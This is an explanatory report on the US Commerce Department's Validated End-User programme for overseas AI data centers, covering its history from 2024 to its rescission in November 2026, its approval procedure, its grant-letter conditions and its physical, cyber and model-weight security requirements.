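# Conditions attached to Validated End-User status for AI chips: security, access limits and inspection

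## What Validated End-User status is and how it came to cover AI data centers

Validated End-User (VEU) status is advance approval from the US government that lets suppliers ship certain controlled goods to a foreign company without applying for permission each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, created the status in 2007 and used it for sites in China and India. On 2 October 2024, BIS opened a second form, Data Center VEU, to overseas data centers that wanted advanced AI chips. To get this approval, a data center had to accept conditions on its security, on who could enter it or use its computers, and on inspection by US officials. BIS removed Data Center VEU on 19 November 2026. Similar requirements now appear in export licences, lists of approved companies and general rules.

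### Why an AI chip may need a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the BIS rules that determine which exports need permission. They also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are handovers within a single foreign country. Sensitive goods, software and technology appear on the Commerce Control List, each with a classification number. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

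A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the applicant has described in detail. BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on applications, sets out the instructions. For an export from the United States, the applicant must be a person in the United States, normally the seller. The applicant names the purchaser, any intermediary, the company that will take delivery and the end user, if different, then classifies each item and explains its intended use. BIS does not accept "research" or "manufacturing" as an explanation.

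Officials then judge the application under a review policy that varies with the item and the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can give a strong reason for an exception, while "case-by-case review" starts without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

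AI chips came under these controls in October 2022. BIS regards AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the Federal Register notice that created Data Center VEU, BIS warned that models trained on advanced chips could make it easier to build cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, speed up military planning, and help with mass surveillance. It also cited a February 2024 US intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for surveillance and weapons.

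The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, work on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded the list of countries through two rules, including *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

One is Country Group D:5. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts the group at 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside it.

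The other is the Entity List, on which BIS names specific foreign parties. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. A company can be on the list even if it is in a country with no chip restrictions of its own.

After October 2023, a chip could need a licence because of where it was going or who was behind the purchase. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of restricted destinations at about 40. They included most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A company also needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This rule applied to data centers anywhere in the world, even in a country that was otherwise unrestricted.

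The destination trigger caused the problem for data centers. Even if a cloud company in a Gulf state had no Chinese owner and no military customer, its suppliers would still need a licence to ship it chips because of the country the chips were going to.

### One approval in place of many licences

VEU status deals with that problem by moving the approval from the transaction to the buyer. A licence covers only what one applicant has described, but any exporter can ship to a validated end user at once, provided the item is on the list that BIS has approved for that buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program* describes this benefit, along with greater certainty about supply. BIS vets the buyer once, at the start, and then relies on its continuing good behaviour. The buyer, a foreign company, therefore takes on obligations directly to the US government, which causes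 much of the difficulty with the data-center conditions.

BIS named the first five holders, all in China, in October 2007 in *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). A correction published later that month confirms the number (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). The entry for an Indian holder, a General Electric research site in Bangalore, dates from July 2009.

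These approvals were narrow. Each entry on the public list gives the company, the approved items by classification number and the street addresses where the items may go. For example, the Shanghai, Beijing, Wuxi and Wuhan depots of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, may receive certain equipment, materials and software. Its Xi'an site may receive these and some technical know-how, while its Chinese headquarters may receive only the know-how. None of the entries in the May 2026 version of the list covers the advanced AI chips that BIS began to control in 2022.

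### Data Center VEU, October 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the extension to data centers on 30 September 2024, and it took effect two days later. The older form was from then on called General VEU. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presents the change as serving two aims. Exporters would no longer need many separate licences, and data centers with advanced AI systems would have to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity before the chips arrived.

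In the Federal Register notice, BIS judged that operators in some of the countries where a licence was required could run AI chips in a "highly trusted" setting, and that the benefits of supplying them could be significant. It kept the general licence requirement for those countries but made an exception for individual companies that could show they deserved it.

Data Center VEU was open to sites in countries where the most powerful AI chips needed a licence, except the D:5 countries. That exception shut out China, which had the largest group of holders under the older General VEU. The new status covered a wider range of goods, though. A data center could request anything on the Commerce Control List that it needed and that required a licence for its location, so the same approval could cover servers and networking equipment as well as chips. BIS excluded certain military items, known in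 the EAR as the "600 series", and items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

BIS also set stricter rules for moving goods after delivery. General VEU allowed transfers within the country, but a Data Center VEU holder needed separate permission to move chips anywhere except to another of its own approved locations.

An applicant had to give BIS, among other things, a list of current and potential customers, an account of any dealings with parties on the Entity List or other US restriction lists, the data center's security plans, and an explanation of how much computing power each use required. The End-User Review Committee then considered the request. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies.

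The committee also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. The official texts differ slightly on how firm this requirement was. According to the press release, the programme "may include" assurances from the host government, but under the Federal Register notice, an interested company's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give them. An operator would have been wise to plan for the stricter version, under which approval depended partly on diplomacy that no company could settle alone.

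If the committee agreed, BIS would send the company a letter that granted the status, listed the permitted items and stated the conditions, which bound the holder for as long as it used the authorization. BIS gave five examples of what a data center might have to promise:

- It would put physical and logical security measures in place, "logical" meaning protections in software and networks such as passwords and access rights.
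- It would refuse access to individuals working for entities or countries of concern.
- It would refuse access to any national working for, or on behalf of, a party on the Entity List.
- It would let US government officials inspect the site as necessary to check whether it was meeting its conditions.
- It would not provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

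These were only examples. BIS intended to fit the conditions of each letter to the national security and foreign policy risks of the case, so two data centers could have ended up with different obligations. The list gives no figure for the computing thresholds and does not define "country of concern". Elsewhere in the same notice, BIS uses the phrase "destinations of concern" for country groups that include many more countries than the arms-embargoed states. If "country of concern" had that wider meaning, the example conditions could have barred people working for the governments of countries that were eligible to host the data centers. BIS is unlikely to have wanted this, so a narrower reading is more plausible, but an applicant in October 2024 had no published text that settled the point.

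### The split of January 2025

BIS had said in its September announcement that more regulation of data centers was coming. The new rules came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". This Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers, and limited how much computing power many of them could import.

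Approved data centers mattered far more under the caps than before, and BIS divided Data Center VEU into two kinds. An export-filing notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), gives the official description of both. Universal VEU gave a company a single authorization to build data centers around the world, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but limited the share of its computing power it could place abroad. National VEU was for data centers in named locations, and their chips counted towards a running total for the country. BIS measured these amounts in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it works on.

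Both kinds were for operators that owned their computing capacity. An owner that could not vouch for everything in the application, perhaps because another firm ran the building, had to identify the other companies involved.

The split also standardized most of the conditions. The October 2024 notice had given five examples and left the rest to the grant letter. BIS now published a standard set of requirements, Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which a company had to follow to keep its status, so an operator could read most of its obligations in advance. By the end of January 2025, the US export-filing system had a code for each kind of status, C76 for Universal and C77 for National, for exporters to enter on their declarations.

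### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Days before that deadline, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under the new Trump administration, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Chipmakers, including Nvidia and AMD, had warned that the limits would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told a Senate hearing that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the European Commission also welcomed the decision.

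That headline was premature. BIS had announced a plan to rescind the rule and had stopped enforcing it, but the text stayed in the EAR for another year and a half. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 also stayed in force, so data centers in the restricted countries still needed a licence or some other authorization. It is hard to say how much use they could make of VEU status in this period. The 17 May 2026 version of Part 748 still contained Data Center VEU as amended in January 2025, including a requirement that holders file reports every January and July. The application procedure was therefore still published, although BIS had said it planned to withdraw the rule that had changed it. Morrison Foerster describes a more general lack of clarity about which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

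The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the official term. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, with it, Data Center VEU.

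BIS dropped the idea of a validated data center altogether, which went further than undoing the January 2025 changes. Data Center VEU was three months older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have gone back to the October 2024 version.

BIS had turned its attention to another risk. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this risk as the use of data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data center, typically by renting it. The November rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data center that supplies large amounts of such power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The fifth example condition of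 October 2024 had the same aim, but it applied only to data centers that had volunteered for VEU status.

### Whether any data center held the status

Almost certainly no data center was approved without being publicly listed. BIS had promised in September 2024 to identify each approved data center by name and location in the EAR. A data center could begin receiving goods under the authorization only once it was listed, so an unlisted grant would have been of no practical use to its holder.

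That list is Supplement No. 7 to Part 748. On 17 May 2026, every entry on it was of the General type. Of the five holders, four were in China (AMD, Applied Materials, Lam Research and a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin) and one was in India (General Electric's site).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a column for the type of VEU to the list in October 2024. It removed three entities that December (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The last revision took effect at the end of December 2025, when BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese operations of several chipmakers. None of these revisions added a data center.

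The May list cannot cover the remaining six months, from 17 May to 19 November 2026. BIS could in principle have granted the status to a data center in that period, but it would have been admitting its first data center under provisions it had been planning to rewrite or rescind for a year.

The timing probably explains much of the empty record. Applications opened in October 2024, the requirements changed in January 2025, and by May BIS had announced that it would replace the framework. An operator had about seven months to prepare its security plans, get its government to take part and pass a review by at least four departments. Anyone studying the conditions therefore has no data center's compliance to examine and has to rely on the texts and on comparable arrangements elsewhere.

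General VEU probably survived the November 2026 rule, but this is not established. Holland & Knight list Data Center VEU among the provisions that BIS removed and do not mention General VEU. BIS's summary of the rule describes rescinding the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, and General VEU had existed for more than 17 years before those regulations. Both points suggest that its five holders still have the status. Neither point proves it, because Data Center VEU also came before the Diffusion Rule and BIS still removed it.

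## What the grant letter contains and what makes a requirement a condition

The regulations describe every step from the request to the grant letter, and they give a fair idea of what a data center's letter would have contained. But many of the requirements an approved data center had to meet would not have been in the letter.

### The request

An operator applied by sending the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a written request for an advisory opinion, which companies normally use to ask how the export rules apply to a planned transaction. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, section 748.15 of the EAR, also let a supplier apply on the data center's behalf. The US government could also nominate a company, which was free to decline.

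The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what a VEU request had to contain. Every applicant had to give its addresses, ownership, ties to governments and armed forces, and the exact classification and performance of each item it wanted. It also had to supply a statement on its letterhead, signed by someone with authority to bind the company. In it, the applicant acknowledged that diverting the goods was illegal, accepted the limits on their use, and agreed to keep records and let US officials review its sites.

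Data center operators had to address ten more points. They had to explain why they needed each controlled item and describe the security at every site (the Supplement gives "around the clock monitoring" as an example). An information security plan covered topics such as logging, staff vetting, incident reporting and, for cloud providers, how they identified tenants and controlled their access. Another plan had to show how the operator would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

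The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed some of these demands in January 2025, when it amended *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. The supply-chain plan now only had to limit specified kinds of Chinese equipment, and only applicants for National VEU still had to list their customers. Those applicants were also newly required to explain how they would verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. The Supplement suggests using ping times, meaning the time a message takes to travel from the chip to a nearby secure server and back. A round trip of a few milliseconds means that the chip cannot be on another continent.

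### The committee's decision

*Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how Commerce handled the early General VEU applications. Before sending an application to the End-User Review Committee, Commerce staff confirmed the applicant's ownership and compliance history, searched for adverse enforcement information, assessed whether the items suited the stated use, and had the intelligence agencies vet the parties. BIS kept the committee's procedures for data centers, so it probably kept similar checks too.

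The committee weighed the applicant's record with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent the misuse or diversion of computing resources. It could also ask for a visit before approval. According to GAO, it did not visit the first five Chinese holders before approving them, because its members already knew them from years of licence applications. A newly founded cloud company would have had no such history, so the committee would have found it much harder to skip a visit.

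The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* required a unanimous vote to approve a company or add items to an existing approval, but only a majority to remove a company or an item. The committee had 30 calendar days to decide after all its agencies had the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Because the application was so long, this deadline was a poor guide to the actual wait.

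Approval had to be unanimous, so one department could block it. But an agency that disliked the result could escalate it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, an interagency body that also hears disputes over licences. The June 2007 rule that created VEU status, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (Federal Register, 2007), set out these procedures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still had the same voting rules in force in August 2026.

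A refusal did the applicant no formal harm. It created no new licence requirement, and the company's suppliers could still apply for ordinary licences.

If the committee approved, a Commerce official informed both the applicant and the end user. The October 2024 Federal Register notice describes a letter stating the permitted items "along with any conditions", so a letter could have no conditions. The notice does not list addresses among the letter's contents, but the letter would presumably have named the data centers because the authorization covered only specific ones.

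### Five kinds of obligation

The regulation uses the word "condition" loosely. Paragraph (a)(3) of section 748.15 is headed "Conditions and Restrictions" but mostly lists the factors that the committee considers before approval. The section's introduction uses the same phrase for everything in paragraphs (a) to (f). For the grant letter, the relevant meaning is the narrower one of a term that BIS attached to one company's approval.

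Suppose an operator in Oman, which a law firm's guide on Mondaq lists as eligible, says in its application that guards patrol its building day and night. A year after approval, it dismisses the night guards and relies on cameras.

If the letter required guards at all hours, an operator that used cameras instead has broken a condition, even if the cameras work just as well. Their effectiveness might persuade BIS to change the letter.

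If the letter has no term on guards, an operator that drops its night guards has broken no condition, but its application still has legal force. Paragraph (a)(5) treats the information in a VEU request as "continuing representations of existing facts or circumstances", and the applicant must promptly report any material or substantive change. Losing the night guards at a site with controlled chips very probably qualifies. The operator may therefore make the change, but it is at fault if it doesn't report it to BIS, which can revise the authorization in response.

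This division depends on how BIS drafts the letter. A condition could require the operator to carry out the security plan in its application. Every detail of the plan would then become a condition, even a sentence about guards that was added only to strengthen the application. BIS's example of a commitment to "implement physical and logical security requirements" could have taken that form.

It is also unclear what continuing representations cover. They concern existing facts, but an operator with an unfinished building could only describe the guards it intended to hire. Customer lists raise a similar problem, because a cloud company may gain customers every week and the list in its application soon goes out of date. BIS cannot have wanted a separate notice for each new customer, since holders already had to describe their customers in semiannual reports. A more sensible reading is that a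 new customer was a material change only if it altered the risk, for example through a link to a party on the Entity List. The regulation does not define "material", so a cautious operator would have asked BIS.

Other duties came from section 748.15 itself and bound every holder, whatever its letter contained. The Omani operator would break paragraph (d) if it lent a rack of chips to a sister company across town, because that paragraph allowed a data center to use the goods only at its own facility in an authorized location. The same paragraph banned any use covered by Part 744 of the EAR, which deals with dangerous users and uses, such as work on nuclear or chemical weapons.

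The words "own facility" in the data-center text could have caused trouble for operators that rented space. A General VEU holder could also use a site over which it showed "effective control", but the data-center text had no such alternative. By January 2025, BIS had recognized that different companies might own the building, own the chips and provide the guards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives this as a reason for splitting Data Center VEU in two.

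Before its first shipment, an exporter had to obtain a signed certification from the data center under paragraph (e), covering the use of the goods and compliance with VEU requirements. An exporter that shipped without one broke the rule, even if the data center kept every condition in its letter.

The certification was also general. The data center promised to comply with all VEU requirements, but the October 2024 text did not oblige it to show its letter to the supplier. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certification without knowing that night guards were a condition. Under an ordinary licence, by contrast, GAO explained that the US exporter is the licensee and has to pass the conditions on to the foreign recipient.

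A host-government assurance was a promise by a state. If Oman's government had assured Washington that it would stop chips from leaving the country without permission, and then let its customs checks lapse, the operator would not have violated anything. It could still have lost its status, because paragraph (a)(4) allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke an authorization and does not limit the grounds.

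The legal basis for requiring such an assurance was thin. The explanatory part of the October 2024 notice mentions assurances, but section 748.15 does not. That section directs the committee to consider the host country's export controls and its support for international export-control arrangements. Since the list of factors was open-ended, the committee could still insist on an assurance and reject a company that lacked one.

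### What outsiders could see

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not publish the grant letters, and its public list of holders has no column for conditions. The list does show some limits, because they define the goods a holder can receive. For example, Boeing's plant in Tianjin could receive certain machine tools only if they were no more accurate than 13 microns. A rule about guards, staff or customers would have appeared only in the letter.

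Outsiders could therefore have confirmed that a data center was approved, and for what, but not what the company had promised in return. Two public entries could have looked identical even if one company had far stricter terms. If BIS had tightened the terms of a letter after a security failure, the public entry would not necessarily have changed. Outsiders also could have learned little from an absence of reported violations, because they would not have known what counted as a violation.

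Some statistics could have helped without exposing any single letter. GAO reported that Commerce approved 1,466 licences for semiconductor equipment and materials bound for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, and that 903 of them carried a condition requiring a check after delivery. But Commerce barred GAO from publishing how many of these checks officials had made, arguing that the figure would help violators, even though such figures had been public before. BIS would probably have been at least as guarded about AI data centers.

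### When conditions lapse

A holder accepts conditions in exchange for receiving goods without a licence. Under paragraph (h) of section 748.15, the conditions attached to an item therefore end once the item no longer needs a licence for the holder's location. They also end if the item qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR, although the holder must then meet the terms of the exception. The holder remains responsible for earlier violations, officials can still review the old records, and the ordinary export rules still limit where the holder can resell the chips.

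Paragraph (h) covers "item-specific" conditions. A ban on using a certain chip for a certain customer clearly fits. A duty to keep guards at the gate is harder to place, because it protects the whole building. If half the chips inside had stopped needing a licence, the guards would presumably have had to stay to protect the other half. The text does not cover what happened to a site-wide condition if none of the chips needed a licence any more.

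The November 2026 rule would have tested this paragraph if there had been any holders. Under the Diffusion Rule's text, chips for Poland needed a licence. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) put Poland in the "middle tier", whose countries faced limits on their imports. The November rule ended the worldwide licence requirement but, as Morrison Foerster explain, restored the earlier requirements for the country groups that had faced them. A Polish holder could have argued that its item-specific conditions had lapsed, while an Omani holder with the same chips could not.

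### Tailored conditions or standard terms

BIS justified writing separate conditions for each data center by arguing that risks differ. A state-backed operator planning to install tens of thousands of chips, with a Chinese telecoms company among its tenants, needs closer control than a university cluster in Moldova. A uniform list strict enough for the state-backed operator would burden the university for little benefit. A private letter would also let BIS act on intelligence that the government would never publish, perhaps by excluding a particular contractor, and would keep details of the site's defences from anyone who wanted to defeat them.

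The drawback was that the applicant had to complete the whole application before it knew which customers or staff the letter would exclude. It also could not tell whether a competitor had received easier terms.

Supplement No. 10 reduced that uncertainty by setting standard terms on security, people and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) titled it "Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines", but a summary on JD Supra (2025) describes some of its paragraphs as baseline security obligations. By the end of January 2025, Hughes Hubbard & Reed was advising middle-tier companies to re-examine their compliance programs and their business with arms-embargoed countries. Publishing the terms also let BIS schedule three of the paragraphs to take effect in January 2026, a year after the rule came out.

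Standard terms also have drawbacks. A restricted company can read a published threshold and order just under it. One list also has to suit very different operators, and even in the rule that introduced the list, BIS had to create two kinds of holder and asked only one of them for customer lists. To change a standard term, BIS would have had to amend the regulation for every holder, whereas changing a tailored condition needed only a new letter. Amending the regulation was less of an obstacle than it sounds, though, because the law exempts BIS's export rules from the usual period of public comment.

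The argument for secrecy is convincing for guard positions and anything based on intelligence. It is much weaker for the meaning of "country of concern", which every applicant needed to know and whose publication would have revealed little. A published minimum with confidential additions would have kept most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication. The January 2025 system came fairly close to this, since a National VEU approval still specified the locations and scale that BIS had accepted for that company.

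Officials later considered tying the terms to the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that Commerce withdrew in early 2026. The draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, required on-site inspections for medium-sized installations, and reserved assurances between governments for the largest, at around 200,000 chips for one organization in one country. Chip count is a crude measure of risk, since a small cluster can still serve a military customer, but the draft would have let an operator work out in advance whether it needed its government's help.

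## Physical and logical security of the data center

The security requirements are the most technically detailed of the conditions. They cover physical security, which restricts access to the machines, and logical security, which restricts access to the systems running on them.

Whether physical or logical security matters more depends on the threat. Theft of chips is mainly a physical problem, because a thief has to carry the hardware out. Unauthorised use is mainly a logical problem, because someone with a stolen password, or a customer who signed up under a false name, can run a model on the chips from another continent. Tampering can be either, since an intruder might open a server and attach a device, or replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) over the network.

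Operators also have to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore describes weight theft as a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries. A thief would most likely copy the weights over a network, though an employee could also carry them out on a storage drive.

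A failure in either physical or logical security often undoes the other. Electronic door locks run on software, so a hacker may be able to open them. A technician with physical access to the server can get around protections that would stop a remote attacker.

### What applicants had to describe in October 2024

The October 2024 Federal Register notice required an applicant's information security plan to cover monitoring, logging, tenant access and incident reporting. The plan also had to include a cybersecurity plan that addressed the relevant standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems.

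A log records who did what on a system and when, and after a password theft it may be the only way to find out what the thief accessed. Cloud providers also had to describe the default settings each tenant started with, and every operator had to describe its network's layout and service providers.

Applicants had to describe all of this, but BIS published no minimum standard. An applicant could have answered the question about logs by saying it kept them for a week or for a year. The End-User Review Committee would have had to decide case by case whether the answer was good enough and whether to write a stricter requirement into the grant letter.

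### The January 2025 standard

Paragraph 14 of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required every VEU data center to comply with NIST 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". Paragraph 1 also accepted a credible plan to meet security standards, so a new operator could apply before its building was finished and certified.

NIST 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security measures, or controls. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, selects controls from it for cloud companies that want to sell to US government agencies. Its High baseline is the strictest selection, with about 400 controls covering areas such as encryption, backups, access rights and emergency power.

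BIS then named nine controls that a data center had to meet as well:

| Control | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access rights follow a person's job role |
| AT-2(1) | Security training includes practical exercises, such as fake phishing emails |
| CA-8(3) | Testers try to get past the building's physical barriers |
| CM-7(4) | The operator keeps a list of forbidden software and blocks it |
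| CM-11(2) | Only users with explicit special privileges can install software |
| IR-4(14) | The operator runs a security operations center, a team that watches for attacks and responds to them |
| PE-3(3) | Guards control chosen entry points to the facility 24 hours a day |
| PM-3 | Budget plans include the money that security needs |
| PS-7 | Contractors' staff follow the operator's personnel security rules |

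Under CA-8(3), a tester might dress as an air-conditioning engineer and try to follow an employee through a locked door. If the tester gets in, the operator learns of a weakness that a review of its paperwork would not have shown. AC-3(7) limits the damage an intruder can do. The technician who replaces fans has a badge for the server hall but no login, while a database administrator has a login but no badge. A serious theft would need both, so stealing one person's credentials would not be enough.

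Including PS-7 in the list added nothing, because FedRAMP High already contained it. CM-7(4) lets all software run unless the operator has banned it, but FedRAMP High already required the stricter opposite, in which nothing runs unless the operator has approved it. An operator that met the stricter control would presumably have satisfied BIS too, so it is unclear why BIS listed CM-7(4).

In paragraph 14, BIS also told operators to treat the weights of advanced models, and secret techniques for training them, as "high" under FIPS 199. This federal standard rates information by the harm that would follow if someone disclosed it (confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). "High" means severe or catastrophic harm. BIS chose this rating for all three, but protecting availability can make confidentiality harder to protect, because operators keep backups, often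 at a second site, and each backup of a model's weights is another copy that someone could steal.

Each year, an outside assessor had to attest that the data center met the NIST requirements. The assessor had to be a Third-Party Assessment Organization, a firm recognized by FedRAMP's management office, and had to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. Coalfire, an American firm that sells such assessments, notes that the data center had to find a qualified assessor itself. The operator would therefore have chosen, and presumably paid, the firm that judged it. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which people accept partly because an auditor that signs false accounts risks its licence. An assessor that gave a false attestation would have risked its FedRAMP recognition.

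A bigger gap is that the assessor's yearly attestation covered only "the above NIST 800-53 requirements". Supplement No. 10 did not require an outside assessor to check compliance with the rules on windows, seizure, tampering, model weights, shipping or disposal. For those, BIS relied on the operator to monitor itself and report its own failures, and on what BIS officials found in records or on a visit.

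### The building, tampering and seizure

Supplement No. 10 prohibited windows in server core areas, since people could enter or see the equipment through them. It also applied three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, the US Defense Department's design manual for the secure rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. A VEU data center would have needed some features of such a room, but would not have had to meet the full standard.

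Outside, the operator needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or a perimeter intrusion detection system "with a 15-minute response time". The wording does not specify whether the 15 minutes also applied to patrols, or who had to respond.

The Omani operator that replaced its night guards with cameras could have dropped the patrol if it had installed a proper detection system with a fast enough response, but PE-3(3) still required guards on the doors at all hours.

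Fifteen minutes is a reasonable limit for bulk hardware theft. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a gang would need time, equipment and a lorry to remove many servers. The limit does little against tampering, because an intruder can plug a small device into a server in less than a minute.

BIS required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". The hardware might be a seal or a switch that detects when someone opens the case. The software might check at every start-up that the firmware still carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and refuse to run if it does not. Data center operators can fit seals themselves, but they cannot redesign a chip or its firmware, so they relied on the chipmaker for much of the protection that BIS required of them.

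BIS also wanted procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", but did not specify seizure by whom. A company can rely on contracts and courts to stop a creditor or landlord from seizing the chips, but it can do very little to stop the host country's army or police. It could make the chips less useful to them by erasing the data or, if the manufacturer supports it, disabling the chips remotely. The host-government assurance addressed the danger of seizure more directly because it came from the party most able to seize the chips.

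The operator also had to plan its defences in layers, so that an attacker who got past one would meet another. The plan had to consider who might attack, where the site was weak, how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do. This requirement left some room for local judgment, unlike the fixed ones.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

Paragraph 15, on AI systems, required operators to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They also had to take the recommended actions for each cybersecurity goal that the sheet cross-references. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote these goals as a voluntary minimum for essential industries, and they include basics such as changing default passwords. BIS made this advice mandatory, but advice tends to use words like "consider",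 and it is not obvious how an operator proves that it has complied with a recommendation worded that way.

The strictest rules covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. These weights fell under a new export category, 4E091. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organization used. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine how fast each one needed to send data out, and block any faster transfers.

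Under a further BIS rule, any interface fast enough to transfer the whole model out in six months or less could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API. An API lets programs make a fixed set of requests, such as asking the model a question.

Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold is

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

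AI models generate text in tokens, word fragments of roughly four characters each, so 63,000 bytes per second is about 16,000 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, a chatbot with a little over 300 simultaneous users would exceed this limit. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow API.

The limit slows an attacker who has already broken in and is trying to smuggle the weights out disguised as normal traffic. It does not prevent the theft, but it gives the operator months to notice.

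An attacker could get around the six-month test in two ways. The first is to use several interfaces at once, because BIS applied the test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces that would each need seven months to transfer the model could together transfer it in about three weeks, and an operator would have had to add up the flows itself to see this. The second is to leave the weights alone and train a copycat model on the original's answers. The answers take far less data than the weights, so a cap on bytes barely slows this kind of copying. BIS required operators to secure the API against "model extraction attacks" but did not say how.

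### One server, from factory to disposal

Suppose the Omani operator orders a server with eight AI chips under the January 2025 standard.

Under paragraph 16, the operator and its supplier must agree on a shipment security plan before the server leaves the factory. They use "validated" shipping companies, though BIS did not say who validates them, and seal the crate so that any tampering shows. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of each handover that identifies the one party responsible for the crate at any moment. The operator is responsible for the chips throughout the journey, even while another company is carrying them.

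When a shipment arrives, staff check the seals and compare the serial numbers with the order. If a chip is missing, the operator has 30 days to report the loss to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A stolen chip can cross several borders in that time, and the reporting requirement does not make clear whether the 30 days run from the loss or from its discovery.

The server then goes into a windowless hall behind guarded doors, where paragraph 14 requires access roles, tamper detection and a yearly assessment. Once customers start using the server, paragraph 15 requires the operator to log what they do, including any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If an AI developer wants to keep the weights of a 4E091 model on the server, the operator normally has to refuse. Outside a short list of low-risk countries, paragraph 8 allows such weights only in facilities owned or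 operated by a company from one of those countries or by a subsidiary of such a company. An Omani operator with a parent company in a listed country could accept the weights, but it would first have to move every other customer's data off the server.

Section 748.15 requires a VEU to get separate permission from BIS before sending controlled goods to another country, even for a repair. If a chip fails and a manufacturer abroad asks for it back, the operator has to keep guarding it until the permission arrives.

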